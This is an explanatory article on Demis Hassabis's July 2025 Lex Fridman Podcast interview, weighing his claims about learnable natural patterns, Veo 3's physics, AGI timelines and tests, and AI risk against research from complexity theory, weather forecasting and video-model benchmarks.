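# Demis Hassabis on the Lex Fridman Podcast (July 2025): learnable nature, AGI timelines and p(doom)

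## What was the interview, and what does a reader need to know first?

Demis Hassabis is a British artificial intelligence researcher who co-founded DeepMind and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. On 23 July 2025 Lex Fridman, a podcaster and research scientist at MIT, published an interview with him lasting about two and a half hours. Hassabis was then chief executive of Google DeepMind, one of a handful of labs trying to build artificial general intelligence, or AGI. He uses the term for a system that consistently matches all the cognitive functions of the human brain and can also invent. Much of the conversation was about what such systems could learn, when AGI might arrive and how much harm it could cause.

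Four of his claims carry most of the weight:

- An ordinary computer running a learning algorithm can efficiently discover and model any pattern found in nature.
- Google DeepMind's video generator, Veo 3, has picked up a practical sense of physics from video alone, which hints that much of reality is learnable in the same way.
- The chance of AGI by 2030 is about 50%.
- The risk of catastrophe from AI is "definitely non-zero", but nobody knows enough to put a number on it.

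### The episode

This was Hassabis's second appearance on the show, after episode *#299* in 2022. The outline of this episode, *#475*, begins with the learnability of nature and the P versus NP problem, then covers Veo 3, video games, the program-writing system AlphaEvolve, AI as a researcher, the simulation of a living cell and the origin of life. AGI comes up a little over fifty minutes in, followed by scaling, computing power, energy, human nature, Google's place in the AI race, the market for AI talent, programming jobs and the mathematician John von Neumann. Fridman asks about catastrophe just before the two-hour mark and about consciousness near the end. Hassabis's part ends at 02:11:29, and Fridman spends the rest of the episode on a speech by David Foster Wallace and on his own academic record.

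The quotations come from the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*, which was typed by hand and carries a warning about errors. In places, AlphaEvolve appears as "AlphaVol" and Veo 3 as "VL3". The transcript's timestamps follow the video. The same remarks come about six and a half minutes later in the audio edition because it has advertisements near the start.

Hassabis also discussed topics outside the four claims. He expected that within five to ten years AI could generate open-world games that change with the player's choices. He bet that nuclear fusion and solar power would be the main sources of energy in the coming decades. He predicted a change in jobs ten times as large and ten times as fast as the Industrial Revolution, and urged economists to start planning for it. He disagreed with the physicist Roger Penrose about consciousness and bet that the brain does only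 non-quantum computing, though he left open whether feeling depends on the material that does the computing.

### Hassabis's work and posts

Hassabis came to AI through games. He has played chess since he was four. According to the Royal Society's *Sir Demis Hassabis CBE FREng FRS awarded Nobel Prize in Chemistry 2024* (2024), he was a child chess prodigy, coded the simulation game *Theme Park* at 17, and founded the studio Elixir after a computer science degree at Cambridge. He also worked on the early stages of *Black & White*, in which the player raises a creature that learns from how the player treats it. He later completed a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience at University College London, studying memory and imagination. He told Fridman that all of this was part of one preoccupation with simulation and the limits of what anyone can model (00:28:25), and the interview keeps returning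 to it.

Hassabis founded DeepMind in 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, according to Gizmodo. Google bought the company in January 2014, according to the profile in *Nobel Prize Dialogue*, and later merged it with its Google Brain team to form Google DeepMind. The lab became famous for two systems, AlphaGo and AlphaFold2. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 world titles at the board game Go, by four games to one in Seoul in 2016. AlphaFold2, which Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper presented in 2020, predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Hassabis received a quarter of the Nobel Prize for the protein work, according to the official facts page, *Demis Hassabis*.

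Hassabis no longer runs Google DeepMind. He and Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent company, Alphabet, told staff about the change on 5 August 2026 in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Hassabis became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, and remained head of Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over the lab as senior vice president, reporting to Pichai. He oversees the development of Gemini, Google's main family of AI models, along with frontier research and the Gemini app.

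Hassabis explained the change by saying that AGI now felt "close at hand" and that he wanted time for the big picture. The press put more weight on Google's troubles. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, reported that the next flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, was months behind its June target and that Jumper had left for the rival lab Anthropic. Axios reported in *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) that Google did not attribute the change to any delay. The two accounts can both be true. Pichai wrote that he and Hassabis had been discussing such a role for a long time, and a difficult summer may have determined the timing.

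### Model-guided search

Hassabis bases his view of what computers can learn on a method he sees behind both AlphaGo and AlphaFold. The method is to learn a model of the problem first, then use it to search only where good answers are likely to be.

There are far too many Go positions and protein shapes to check one by one. A Go board has 361 points, each empty, black or white, so there are 3^361 possible arrangements, or about 10^172. Roughly 10^170 of them are legal, the figure Hassabis gave Fridman (00:12:06). The observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and a typical chain could take an estimated 10^300 shapes. A computer that had tested a billion billion shapes every second since the Big Bang would have tested fewer than 10^36.

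Yet proteins in the body fold within milliseconds. Biologists call this Levinthal's paradox. In the slides of his Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI*, Hassabis (2024) concluded that something in the energy landscape must guide the folding. The energy landscape assigns an energy to every possible shape, and a protein tends to settle into a shape with low energy. If a protein can fold without going through every shape, a computer may not have to check every shape either.

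In the lecture, Hassabis describes the general method. It starts with an enormous space of possible answers and an objective function, which scores how good any answer is. A model of the problem, trained on data or in a simulator, then steers a search towards high scores. Hassabis says the method needs a clear score and either plenty of data or an accurate and efficient simulator. Many problems that people care about don't have a clear score.

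AlphaGo fits the description closely. In the middle of a game, a player may have around 250 legal moves, so checking every possibility just four turns ahead means examining almost four billion lines of play. AlphaGo used one neural network to estimate which moves were worth considering and another to estimate who was winning in a given position. If the first network narrows the choice to about five moves a turn, four turns produce 625 lines, and the second network can evaluate the position at the end of each without playing the game out. Monte Carlo tree search combines the two networks. It tries a line, records how promising the result looks, and explores branches with promising results more often. After many thousands of trials, the program plays the move that held up best.

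DeepMind first trained the 2016 version's networks on records of games between strong human players, then had the program play against itself and learn from its mistakes.

Hassabis said that a model captures what is already in its data, and that search lets the system go beyond that (00:32:36). His example is move 37 in the second game against Lee, which no strong player expected and which turned out to be excellent.

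AlphaFold2 doesn't search through candidate shapes the way AlphaGo searches through moves. Hassabis blurred this difference when he told Fridman that in both cases DeepMind built models that "guided the search in a smart way" (00:03:08). AlphaFold2 takes a protein's amino acid sequence, along with the sequences of related proteins from other species, and predicts the structure directly. The related sequences help because two positions in the chain that tend to mutate together are often close together in the folded protein. The network then feeds its prediction back in and refines it over several rounds.

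DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had determined over decades, often spending years on a single protein. At CASP14, the 2020 round of a competition in protein structure prediction, its average error was less than the width of an atom, and the organisers declared the problem solved.

AlphaFold2 is evidence that a network can learn the regularities in a natural system well enough to skip the search, if it has a very good archive to learn from. That is arguably more impressive than a guided search, but it is a different achievement. AlphaFold2 also gives what Hassabis calls a "static picture" (00:43:49), which shows a protein's finished shape but not the motion that produced it.

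### AlphaEvolve and Veo 3 in mid-2025

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, improves computer programs and again relies on search. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, proposes changes to a piece of code. An automatic test scores each new version, and an evolutionary algorithm keeps the better ones as starting points for further proposals. One of its early results was a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the best general method since 1969 had needed 49. Hassabis said AlphaEvolve was very good at improving a particular thing that someone had specified, but that people still made various decisions along the way and its gains were incremental (01:00:06 to 01:01:21).

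Veo 3, from the same month, turns a written description of a scene into a video clip of about eight seconds with matching sound. It is a diffusion model, so it starts from random noise and removes the noise step by step until a coherent video remains, without the kind of search described above. Nobody programmed the behaviour of light or water into it. Hassabis said it extracted whatever it knows about them from YouTube videos, which impressed him because he had once written physics engines for games by hand and remembered how painstaking the work was (00:13:16). In mid-2025 a viewer could watch a Veo clip but not interact with it. Hassabis named interactive video as a next stage on the way to what he calls a world model, which is a learned model that predicts how an environment changes, including in response to actions.

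### The terms from computer science, and p(doom)

A classical computer is any non-quantum computer, from a laptop to a data centre full of AI chips. Neural networks run on these machines, so a classical computer can do anything a neural network can. Hassabis relies on this point because ten or twenty years ago many people would have guessed that predicting protein structures needed a quantum computer (00:08:53).

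When computer scientists call a method efficient, they usually mean that it runs in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. For a problem of size 100, a method that needs the square of the size finishes in 10,000 steps. A method that needs 2 to the power of the size takes about 10^30 steps, and increasing the size by one doubles that.

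P versus NP is the question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve, with "quick" meaning polynomial time. For example, a completed Sudoku grid is quick to check, but no known method of solving the puzzles stays fast as the grids get larger. A positive answer would require a method that stays fast on every instance, including the hardest. The question was still open in December 2026, and most experts expect the answer to be no. It comes up in the interview because Hassabis thinks that doing a lot of computation in advance to learn a good model can make the later search run in polynomial time.

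P(doom), a term from the debate about AI risk, is a person's estimated probability that AI leads to human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Definitions vary, so two people may be estimating the probability of different events. Fridman's version was the probability that human civilization destroys itself (01:58:08). That wording doesn't mention AI, but Hassabis answered as if it did.

### Where Hassabis was speaking from

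Hassabis led Google DeepMind, which was racing to build the technology he was assessing and had made Veo 3 and AlphaEvolve. He called the field "unbelievably competitive" (01:18:59). He credited Google's and DeepMind's research groups with perhaps 80 to 90% of the breakthroughs behind modern AI (01:05:13) and said he would back his own people to make the next one. When Fridman asked for the probability that Google DeepMind would win, he replied that winning was the wrong way to look at it (01:35:56). Sebastian Mallaby, who wrote a book about Hassabis, discusses him in Software Engineering Daily's *Demis Hassabis and the Race to Build AI with Sebastian Mallaby* (2026). The episode notes describe a founder who wanted AGI built safely and deliberately, and who fifteen years later found himself in a race between rival labs and countries.

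A chief executive in that position has reasons to sound confident about progress, since investors and recruits are listening, but it would be too cynical to read the whole interview that way. Dan Shipper, an entrepreneur whom Axios quotes, thinks Hassabis ranks research such as world models above the coding ability Google needs to compete, which suggests that his fascination with Veo's physics is sincere. His confidence in his team now looks less justified. He named Noam Shazeer as evidence of its depth (01:03:13) and thanked Jeff Dean and Oriol Vinyals for leading the work on Gemini (01:18:22). Nolan reported that by August 2026 Shazeer had gone to OpenAI and Dean was leaving to start a company with Vinyals.

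## Can ordinary computers learn nature's patterns, and does Veo show it?

Hassabis put the conjecture on a slide near the end of his Nobel lecture in December 2024. He proposed that a classical learning algorithm can efficiently discover and model "any pattern that can be generated or found in nature". He told Fridman that Nobel lectures are supposed to be a little provocative (00:02:32), but he clearly means it. According to the University of Cambridge's *Driving scientific discovery with AI*, he repeated the idea at Cambridge in March 2025 and called himself "Turing's champion", after Alan Turing, who devised the standard mathematical model of an ordinary computer.

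### The argument from selection

Hassabis starts from Levinthal's paradox and argues that proteins fold quickly because evolution kept the ones that worked. He extends this to things that aren't alive, such as mountains shaped by weathering and planets in orbits that lasted. He calls this "survival of the stablest" (00:04:03). He argues that anything that has come through such a process has structure, which a neural network may be able to learn and use to find the answer quickly.

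He said one exception may be splitting a large number into its prime factors. If numbers hold no pattern, there is nothing to learn, and the only options are brute force or a quantum computer. Another may be chaotic systems, where a tiny difference at the start leads to a completely different outcome. He put cellular automata, grids of cells that follow simple rules but produce complicated behaviour, right on the boundary, though he thought a computer could probably just simulate them (00:10:09).

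In *Can AI Solve Science?*, the physicist Stephen Wolfram describes a hard limit that he calls computational irreducibility. For some systems, even someone who knows the rules has to run the system forward to find the result. He and Hassabis may not disagree about much here. Running a cellular automaton for a thousand steps is efficient in the polynomial-time sense, but a learned model adds nothing to it.

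Fridman suggested calling the class of problems Hassabis had in mind "learnable natural systems". Hassabis replied that he was working on something like it with a few colleagues in his spare moments (00:06:17). He doesn't appear to have published a definition since, and his informal statements of the idea vary in strength. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science*, a conversation in the journal *Dædalus* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), he suggested only that "most" natural systems may be learnable. But in *The future of intelligence*, a late 2025 episode of Google DeepMind: The Podcast, he guessed that ordinary computers might be able to model everything in the universe.

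The weak step in the argument is from structure to learnability. Planetary orbits, one of Hassabis's examples, have lasted for billions of years, but the astronomer Jacques Laskar found in 1989 that the inner solar system is chaotic, with prediction errors growing roughly tenfold every ten million years. So a system can survive for a long time and still be unpredictable in detail. Selection can even favour unpredictability, as with moths that fly erratically when a bat attacks.

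### Patterns that no efficient learner can find

Hassabis doesn't define "pattern" or "efficiently" in the lecture or the interview, and whether his conjecture is true depends on what they mean. The conjecture is true by definition if a pattern is whatever a learner can find. If a pattern is whatever a simple process can produce, the conjecture is false, provided that secure cryptography is possible.

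The computer scientists Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant showed that a general method for learning circuits from examples would break cryptography. With a public-key cipher, for instance, anyone can encrypt their own messages, so an attacker can produce unlimited examples of encrypted messages paired with the originals. If an efficient learner could always learn the decryption rule from such examples, it could decrypt everyone else's messages too. The rule is hard to learn even though anyone who has the key can compute it quickly.

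The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow has probably come closest to a formal theory of the conjecture, although he doesn't mention Hassabis. *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?* (Fortnow, 2026) treats a trained network as a device that can efficiently compute the probability of any string of data. Fortnow then considers a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random key into a long string that no efficient test can distinguish from coin flips. If the key has 256 bits and the output has a million, at most 2^256 of the 2^1,000,000 possible strings can occur, so in principle the output has an enormous amount of structure.

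Fortnow proves that an efficient model can't use any of it. KL(D‖μ) measures how badly the model μ fits the generator's distribution D, and U is the distribution of pure coin flips. If the model fits D at least as well as coin-flipping does, so that KL(D‖μ) ≤ KL(D‖U), then KL(U‖μ) is negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/n, where n is the length of the string. The model can do no better than predict coin flips, even though a short program produced every bit.

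He also describes a case where a good model exists but no efficient process can find it. The data are encrypted messages, each paired with its original. Someone with the cipher's key can compute the probability of any pair, but learning those probabilities from examples would mean breaking the cipher. This is a difficulty for Hassabis's claim that a learner can efficiently discover patterns as well as model them.

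Hassabis's best reply is that ciphers don't occur in nature. He told Fridman that the idea might not hold for "man-made things" (00:04:31). That restriction is sensible, though the lecture's wording doesn't include it. With it, selection gives a decent reason to expect a lot of learnable structure in nature, though not to expect it everywhere.

### Why fast folding doesn't settle P versus NP

In 1998 Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton studied a simplified protein, a string of beads on a cubic grid. Some beads avoid water, and the best fold brings the most of these together. Berger and Leighton proved that finding this fold is NP-hard, so a method that was fast on every chain would show that P equals NP.

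Real proteins still fold quickly. This is consistent with the theorem, which covers every possible chain, including the hardest to fold, whereas a cell contains the chains that evolution kept. A protein that usually got stuck partway through folding would have been little use to the organism. Folding therefore supports the selection argument quite well, but it has no bearing on P versus NP, because neither the cell nor AlphaFold has to solve the worst cases.

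Hassabis sometimes connects the two more closely than this allows. On Google DeepMind: The Podcast he said that protein folding and Go had already taken classical computers well beyond what complexity theorists would usually expect. But P versus NP is about problems whose size can grow without limit, whereas a Go board has a fixed size. AlphaGo also didn't have to find the best move, only one good enough to beat people. Tony Wang and colleagues showed the difference in 2023, when they trained a program that beat KataGo, a superhuman Go system, in more than 97% of games by steering it into positions it misjudged.

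He was more careful in *Dædalus*, where he suspected that P is not equal to NP and described the answers his systems find quickly as only approximately optimal. Fortnow accounts for the computation these systems do in advance by treating their trained weights as "advice", a term for information prepared beforehand for all inputs of a given size. Advice can make a computer more powerful, but few researchers expect it to be enough to solve every NP problem quickly. Richard Karp and Richard Lipton showed in 1980 that if it were, a hierarchy of complexity classes that most experts think are separate would collapse.

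Fortnow himself explains the success of machine learning without appealing to a breakthrough on P versus NP. The models don't have to be right every time. They turn whatever they can't work out into probabilities, which is often good enough.

### Quantum computers

A quantum computer would be a physical system, so if the conjecture covers everything nature can generate, a classical machine must be able to match it. Factoring is the obvious difficulty. Kalai (2020), in *The Argument against Quantum Computers, the Quantum Laws of Nature*, notes that Shor's algorithm would let a quantum computer factor an n-digit number in roughly n² steps, while the best known classical methods take time exponential in about the cube root of n. Nobody has published a fast classical method or proved that one is impossible.

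Those classical methods also show that Hassabis's account of factoring is too simple. He told Fridman that either the numbers have a pattern to learn or factoring them requires brute force. Plain trial division takes time exponential in n itself, so reducing the exponent to roughly the cube root of n is a huge improvement, and it comes from structure that mathematicians found. They have not yet found enough structure to make factoring easy.

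The mathematician Gil Kalai argues that useful quantum computers cannot exist, which would save the literal conjecture. He thinks noise will always wipe out their advantage before they can correct their own errors. Kalai (2016), in *The Quantum Computer Puzzle (Expanded Version)*, accepts that a definite demonstration of quantum error correction would refute him. Google's quantum team reported in December 2024 that its Willow chip made fewer errors as the researchers spread the information over more qubits. Error correction should have this effect, so the result counts against Kalai's position. Hassabis is in an awkward position because his own company, Google DeepMind, has been helping that team with its error-correcting codes.

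Hassabis argues in defence that proteins are quantum systems too, and that a classical network approximated their structures without a quantum simulation. This is a fair point, but AlphaFold learned from laboratory measurements of structures that physical processes had already produced. Hassabis seems to accept this, because he said on the podcast that a classical simulation may need data from the quantum system first.

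Hsin-Yuan Huang and colleagues proved a theorem that supports that weaker idea in *Provably efficient machine learning for quantum many-body problems* (2022). For a broad class of quantum materials, a classical algorithm trained on measurements can efficiently predict the properties of related materials in their lowest-energy state. Under standard assumptions, no classical algorithm without such data can offer the same guarantee. This is probably the best formal support Hassabis has, although it covers only some quantum systems.

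### Weather forecasting and chaos

Hassabis mentioned weather prediction as an example of how much computing power fluid dynamics takes (00:13:16), then moved on to Veo. Weather would have been a better example than Veo, because the atmosphere is a chaotic fluid and anyone can check a forecast against what happened.

Traditional weather forecasting solves the equations of fluid motion on a supercomputer. GraphCast, which Remi Lam and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in 2023, learned from about four decades of weather data instead. It makes a ten-day forecast in under a minute on a single AI chip and beat the leading European physics-based forecast on 90% of 1,380 measures. Its successor GenCast, by Ilan Price and colleagues (2025), produces a range of possible forecasts up to 15 days ahead and beat the equivalent European forecast on 97.2% of 1,320 measures. Google's WeatherNext 2,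 from November 2025, can generate hundreds of scenarios from one starting point.

These results are impressive support for the conjecture, because a learned model takes less computation than solving the equations and is more accurate on most measures. Weather is still chaotic, so forecasts lose their detail after a couple of weeks. GenCast handles this by giving probabilities, much as Fortnow's theory would suggest. The models also depend on physics more than you would guess from their scores, because their training data comes from reanalysis, in which a conventional physics-based model fills the gaps between observations.

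In 2023, Tobias Selz and George Craig found that when they made tiny changes to the starting conditions of Pangu-Weather, a learned model from Huawei, the resulting errors grew far too slowly. The model forecast well but had no proper butterfly effect, so a network can apparently predict a chaotic system without reproducing its sensitivity to small changes.

Highfield (2026), in *Digital machines can't even simulate simple chaos faithfully*, goes further and objects to digital computers in general. The objection has some merit. One simple chaotic system starts with a number between 0 and 1, then repeatedly doubles it and drops the whole-number part. In exact arithmetic, almost every starting number gives chaos forever, but a computer that stores 53 binary digits loses one at each step and gets stuck at zero after about fifty steps. This matters less for the conjecture than it sounds if to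 "model" nature means to produce a useful forecast or the right odds, though it would matter a lot if it meant following one exact path indefinitely.

### What Veo 3 has learned

Hassabis infers from Veo 3's coherent clips and realistic liquids, materials and lighting that the system must have some intuitive physics, the kind a child has rather than a PhD student's (00:15:57). If it learned this from YouTube, he reasons, videos of the real world must vary in far fewer ways than their millions of pixels would allow, which he thinks may be "true of most of reality" (00:13:16). He was surprised that watching videos was enough. Five or ten years earlier, he would have expected a system to need a body, or at least simulated actions, to learn that a glass pushed off a table may shatter (00:17:27).

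But Hassabis was judging by eye, "at least at a glance" (00:15:25). Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025), mostly at Google DeepMind, built a stricter test called Physics-IQ in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* They filmed 66 physical experiments, such as a row of dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle, from three angles and twice each. A model receives either a single frame or up to three seconds of video from the start of an eight-second clip, and has to generate the remaining five seconds. The score measures how closely the generated video matches the real recording in its pixels and in where, when and how much things move. A score of 100% means the generated video differs from the recording no more than two takes of the same experiment differ from each other.

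The best model scored 29.5%, and a model's score was unrelated to how realistic its videos looked. That is a direct problem for Hassabis's first step. But the models got some scenarios right, and Motamed and colleagues concluded that learning certain physical principles by observation may be possible.

The test also had flaws. Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) audited it in *Physics-IQ Verified* and found unclear prompts for 69 of the 198 test videos. One prompt described a paintbrush as sitting on a rotating platform when the brush itself was rotating. Another didn't give the speed of a tennis ball, which can't be determined from a still image. They also removed movements unrelated to the experiment from the recordings.

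They then ran six newer models, including OpenAI's Sora 2 and xAI's Grok Imagine, through the old and new versions. Four of the fifteen pairs of models swapped places. Wan 2.2, an open model from Alibaba, fell from first to third, and Sora 2 improved the most but still came fifth. So the original scores probably understated some models' abilities, and small differences in score are weak evidence that one model is better than another. Neither study tested Veo 3.

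Three of the Physics-IQ researchers also helped test Veo 3 for *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (2025), and were more optimistic. Thaddäus Wiedemer and colleagues gave Veo 3 an image and an instruction, then checked whether the video it generated solved a task it hadn't been trained for. They analyzed more than 18,000 videos, with tasks ranging from finding the edges of objects to physical puzzles. On small 5-by-5 mazes, Veo 3 found a valid route within ten attempts 78% of the time, against 14% for Veo 2. This shows that Veo 3 has learned more than how to make attractive videos. But allowing ten attempts is generous, because someone who needs to predict where a falling glass will land has only one.

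A model can predict accurately without having learned the right law. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a network on planetary orbits in simulated solar systems, and it predicted the orbits very well. But when they fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet, the forces didn't follow Newton's law of gravity, and the formula that best described them changed from one sample of solar systems to another. The network seems to have learned rules of thumb that work for orbits and little else.

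The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2011) pointed out in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that the standard theory of learning assumes that the test cases come from the same source as the examples. He compared this to a student who crams for an exam with last year's problems. A scientific explanation also has to work in situations unlike any seen so far, such as the Sun suddenly disappearing. Hassabis said explicitly that he didn't mean Veo had a deep understanding, and his claim holds up reasonably well as a claim about prediction. It is much weaker support for his second step, about the structure of reality, because a network can produce good predictions from shortcuts.

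Hassabis admitted that the second step was a guess about what goes on "under the hood", and researchers are starting to study this. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) measures how a network responds to slight changes in the physical conditions behind its training data. This let the researchers track when particular abilities, such as detecting collisions, emerged during training. A similar study of a large video model would be better evidence than more videos of hydraulic presses.

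### Genie 3 and learning by acting

YouTube videos show many people handling objects and what happens when they do, so a model trained on them is exposed to the results of a great many experiments, though it can't choose the next one. This weakens the argument, made by sceptics of passive learning, that someone who only watches can't separate cause from coincidence and that this is why children poke things.

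Interactive world models remove part of that limitation. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in August 2025, generates a scene from a written description and keeps generating it as the user moves around, at 24 frames a second for a few minutes at a time. This is a harder test of whether a model has learned how a world works than Veo's task of producing one plausible continuation. Genie has to produce a different continuation for each action, and the wall behind the user should still be there when they turn back. Google DeepMind has also put SIMA, an AI agent that plays video games, inside Genie's worlds, so that it can practise in surroundings that Genie generates in real time.

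But an agent in such a world learns Genie's physics, including the mistakes. Hassabis said on the podcast that the models still approximated Newton's laws too roughly to be relied on for robotics. His team was building a benchmark from simple experiments, such as balls rolling down tracks, to measure the errors. The correct answers come from hand-written game engines.

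## When does Hassabis expect AGI, and what would count as AGI?

Hassabis said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that a true AGI would need a world model (00:18:06), along with other abilities that AI systems still lacked. He put the chance of AGI within five years, "so by 2030 let's say", at about 50% (00:52:33). Fridman had introduced this as an estimate that AGI will be here by 2030, leaving out the roughly equal chance that it would take longer. Hassabis didn't say how much longer.

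He also said that his definition of AGI set "quite a high bar". Current systems fell short because their intelligence was jagged, very good at some things and badly flawed at others, and they weren't yet capable of real invention. He hasn't lowered the bar since. In January 2026 he seemed to raise it, when he said at Davos that he also counted working robotics as part of AGI. InternetUA's *«Це вже скоро»: глава Google DeepMind змінив прогноз щодо появи загального ШІ* (2026) reports that in October 2026 he still wanted consistent reasoning and original ideas.

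### The tests he proposed

To check for consistency, Hassabis would test the system on tens of thousands of cognitive tasks that people can do (00:53:28). He would also give a few hundred of the world's top experts a month or two to look for an obvious flaw. If they found none, he would be fairly confident that the system was general.

Hassabis didn't say what score would be enough. A system that handled 99.9% of 20,000 tasks would still fail twenty of them, and whether it counted as AGI would depend a lot on which twenty. Fridman objected that experts would soon take the system's strengths for granted and focus on one weakness, and that people have obvious flaws too. He's right that no human would get through two months of this testing without experts finding a flaw. A fairer test would let the same experts probe a person as well and compare what they found.

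Hassabis agreed that he would also look for "lighthouse moments" like AlphaGo's move 37. His main example, now known as the Einstein test, is to give a system everything written up to 1900 and see whether it comes up with special and general relativity (00:55:33). Another is to ask it to invent a game as deep and elegant as Go. He would want several such feats, in more than one field, as well as the consistency checks.

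Hardly any physicist could pass the Einstein test, so it is a much higher standard than matching a typical person. It makes sense if AGI has to match the best that human brains have done, which is how Hassabis talks about it. The game would be harder to judge. Players can roughly gauge a game's depth from how many levels of skill separate a beginner from a champion, but that could take years of play, and they may never agree about elegance.

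### Trying the Einstein test

The cut-off date greatly affects how hard the test is. Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) describes a later version, in which the system knows everything up to 1911 and has to derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. By 1911 physicists already had special relativity, the idea of four-dimensional spacetime, and Einstein's suggestion that an observer in a closed room cannot tell gravity from acceleration. A system with a 1900 cut-off would have to work out all of that too.

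It would also get little help from data. In 1900, the best-known conflict between Newton's theory of gravity and observation was a drift in Mercury's orbit of about a hundredth of a degree per century. General relativity explains the drift, but nobody could have arrived at the theory by fitting curves to it. Rediscovering the theory is therefore a good test of invention, since Einstein had to choose new starting assumptions and work out what followed from them.

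Michael Hla, an independent researcher, has tried something similar on a small scale. According to AI Productivity's *Can an LLM Trained Only on Pre-1900 Text Rediscover Modern Physics?*, he trained a model with 3.3 billion parameters on about 22 billion tokens (word fragments) of pre-1900 text, then gave it experimental results from the period. Some of its answers were insightful, such as that light must come in separate pieces, but it also explained particles in terms of steam engines and rivers.

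This is weak evidence of what a frontier model could do. Meta trained Llama 3, a 2024 model, on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 700 times as much text. Not enough writing survives from before 1900 to close that gap, so a failure could always be due to too little data. A success would be more informative, provided the training data contained no later text. Digitised old books often include modern introductions, and a few pages on Einstein would invalidate the result.

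### Yann LeCun's objection

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was leaving Meta, said on a podcast in December 2025 that there is "no such thing as general intelligence", The Decoder reported. He thinks human intelligence is specialised and only looks general to humans. Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He wrote that brains are "in fact extremely general".

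LeCun answered with a counting argument. If each of the roughly one million fibres in the optic nerve is either on or off, there are 2^(2^1,000,000) ways to sort the possible signals into "yes" and "no". Describing all the wiring in a brain takes perhaps 3 × 10^15 bits, so a brain can represent at most 2^(3 × 10^15) of those ways, a vanishingly small share.

The counting is correct, but it doesn't weaken Hassabis's position much. Almost all of those rules are random lists of answers that nobody would ever need. If nature is as full of learnable structure as he thinks, a mind can cope with nearly everything it meets while knowing almost none of the possible rules. He also accepted in his reply that any finite system has to specialise to some extent.

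LeCun has a better point about measurement. In 2026 he and several colleagues proposed replacing AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence". According to a later article in The Decoder, they argued that definitions like Hassabis's are either impossible to measure or internally inconsistent. Nobody has a full list of the brain's cognitive functions, so Hassabis's tests can reveal a gap but can't prove there are none.

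Hassabis and LeCun may disagree less than their exchange suggests. The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* (2026) reports that LeCun judges intelligence by how well a system solves new problems without prior training. Hassabis's Einstein test measures much the same ability.

### Scaling, new ideas and self-improvement

Hassabis gave even odds that scaling up existing methods would be enough to reach AGI without new ideas (01:04:17). By scaling, he meant using more computing power for initial training, later refinement and "thinking" when the system answers. Google DeepMind was putting about half its resources into new ideas. He wasn't very worried about running out of human-written data, because he thought there was already enough to build systems that could generate more data.

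These even odds on whether scaling is enough are separate from the 50% chance he gave AGI by 2030. Together, they imply that he saw some chance of somebody finding the missing ideas and making them work within five years, unless he was certain that scaling, if it is enough, would get there in time. For example, if he gave AGI a 70% chance by 2030 in the case where scaling is enough, he would have to give it 30% in the case where it isn't, to get 50% overall.

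He has since been more specific about what those might be. At Davos he spoke of "one or two missing ingredients". He told Kantrowitz, in *Inside Google DeepMind's AI Strategy*, that nobody had solved continual learning, the ability to keep learning after training ends. He also wanted better memory and more efficient use of the context window, which limits how much material a model can work with at once.

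Hassabis doubted in July 2025 that AI was ready to find the missing ideas itself. He said AlphaEvolve needed a specific goal and that an instruction such as "make a better version of yourself" was too vague for it (01:00:55). He compared its improvements to climbing the hill it was already on. He doubted that such a system could have invented the transformer, the 2017 network design behind today's language models. He didn't think anyone had a system that had clearly made a leap of that size (01:02:44). He also wasn't sure that full self-improvement was desirable, because it could lead to a "hard takeoff", a very sudden jump in ability.

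In January he still called the full closing of this loop "an unknown". He could see it working in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, but expected it to be slower in natural science and robotics, where work has to wait for physical experiments and hardware.

OpenAI's figures fit that description fairly well. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models. The agents helped a great deal, but people were still choosing the tasks.

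### Solving problems and posing them

In July 2025 Hassabis thought AI might "eventually" solve something like a Millennium Prize problem (00:38:03), one of seven famous problems in mathematics that each carry a million-dollar prize. A proof of one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, was found with AI in November 2026.

His description of AI's mathematical gains as incremental became outdated just as quickly. It was accurate for AlphaEvolve, which had saved a single multiplication on 4-by-4 matrices. When its method is applied repeatedly to multiply larger n-by-n matrices, the work grows as n^2.79 instead of n^2.81. Mathematicians already had methods with an exponent of about 2.37. According to Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026), OpenAI published a method with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, in October 2026, and in November its AI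 proved that no method can do better.

The November proof is the more telling result for Hassabis's argument. A system like AlphaEvolve can keep finding better programs, but that can't prove that no better one exists. Many researchers had also expected the answer to be 2, so the AI did more than fill in the details of an accepted view.

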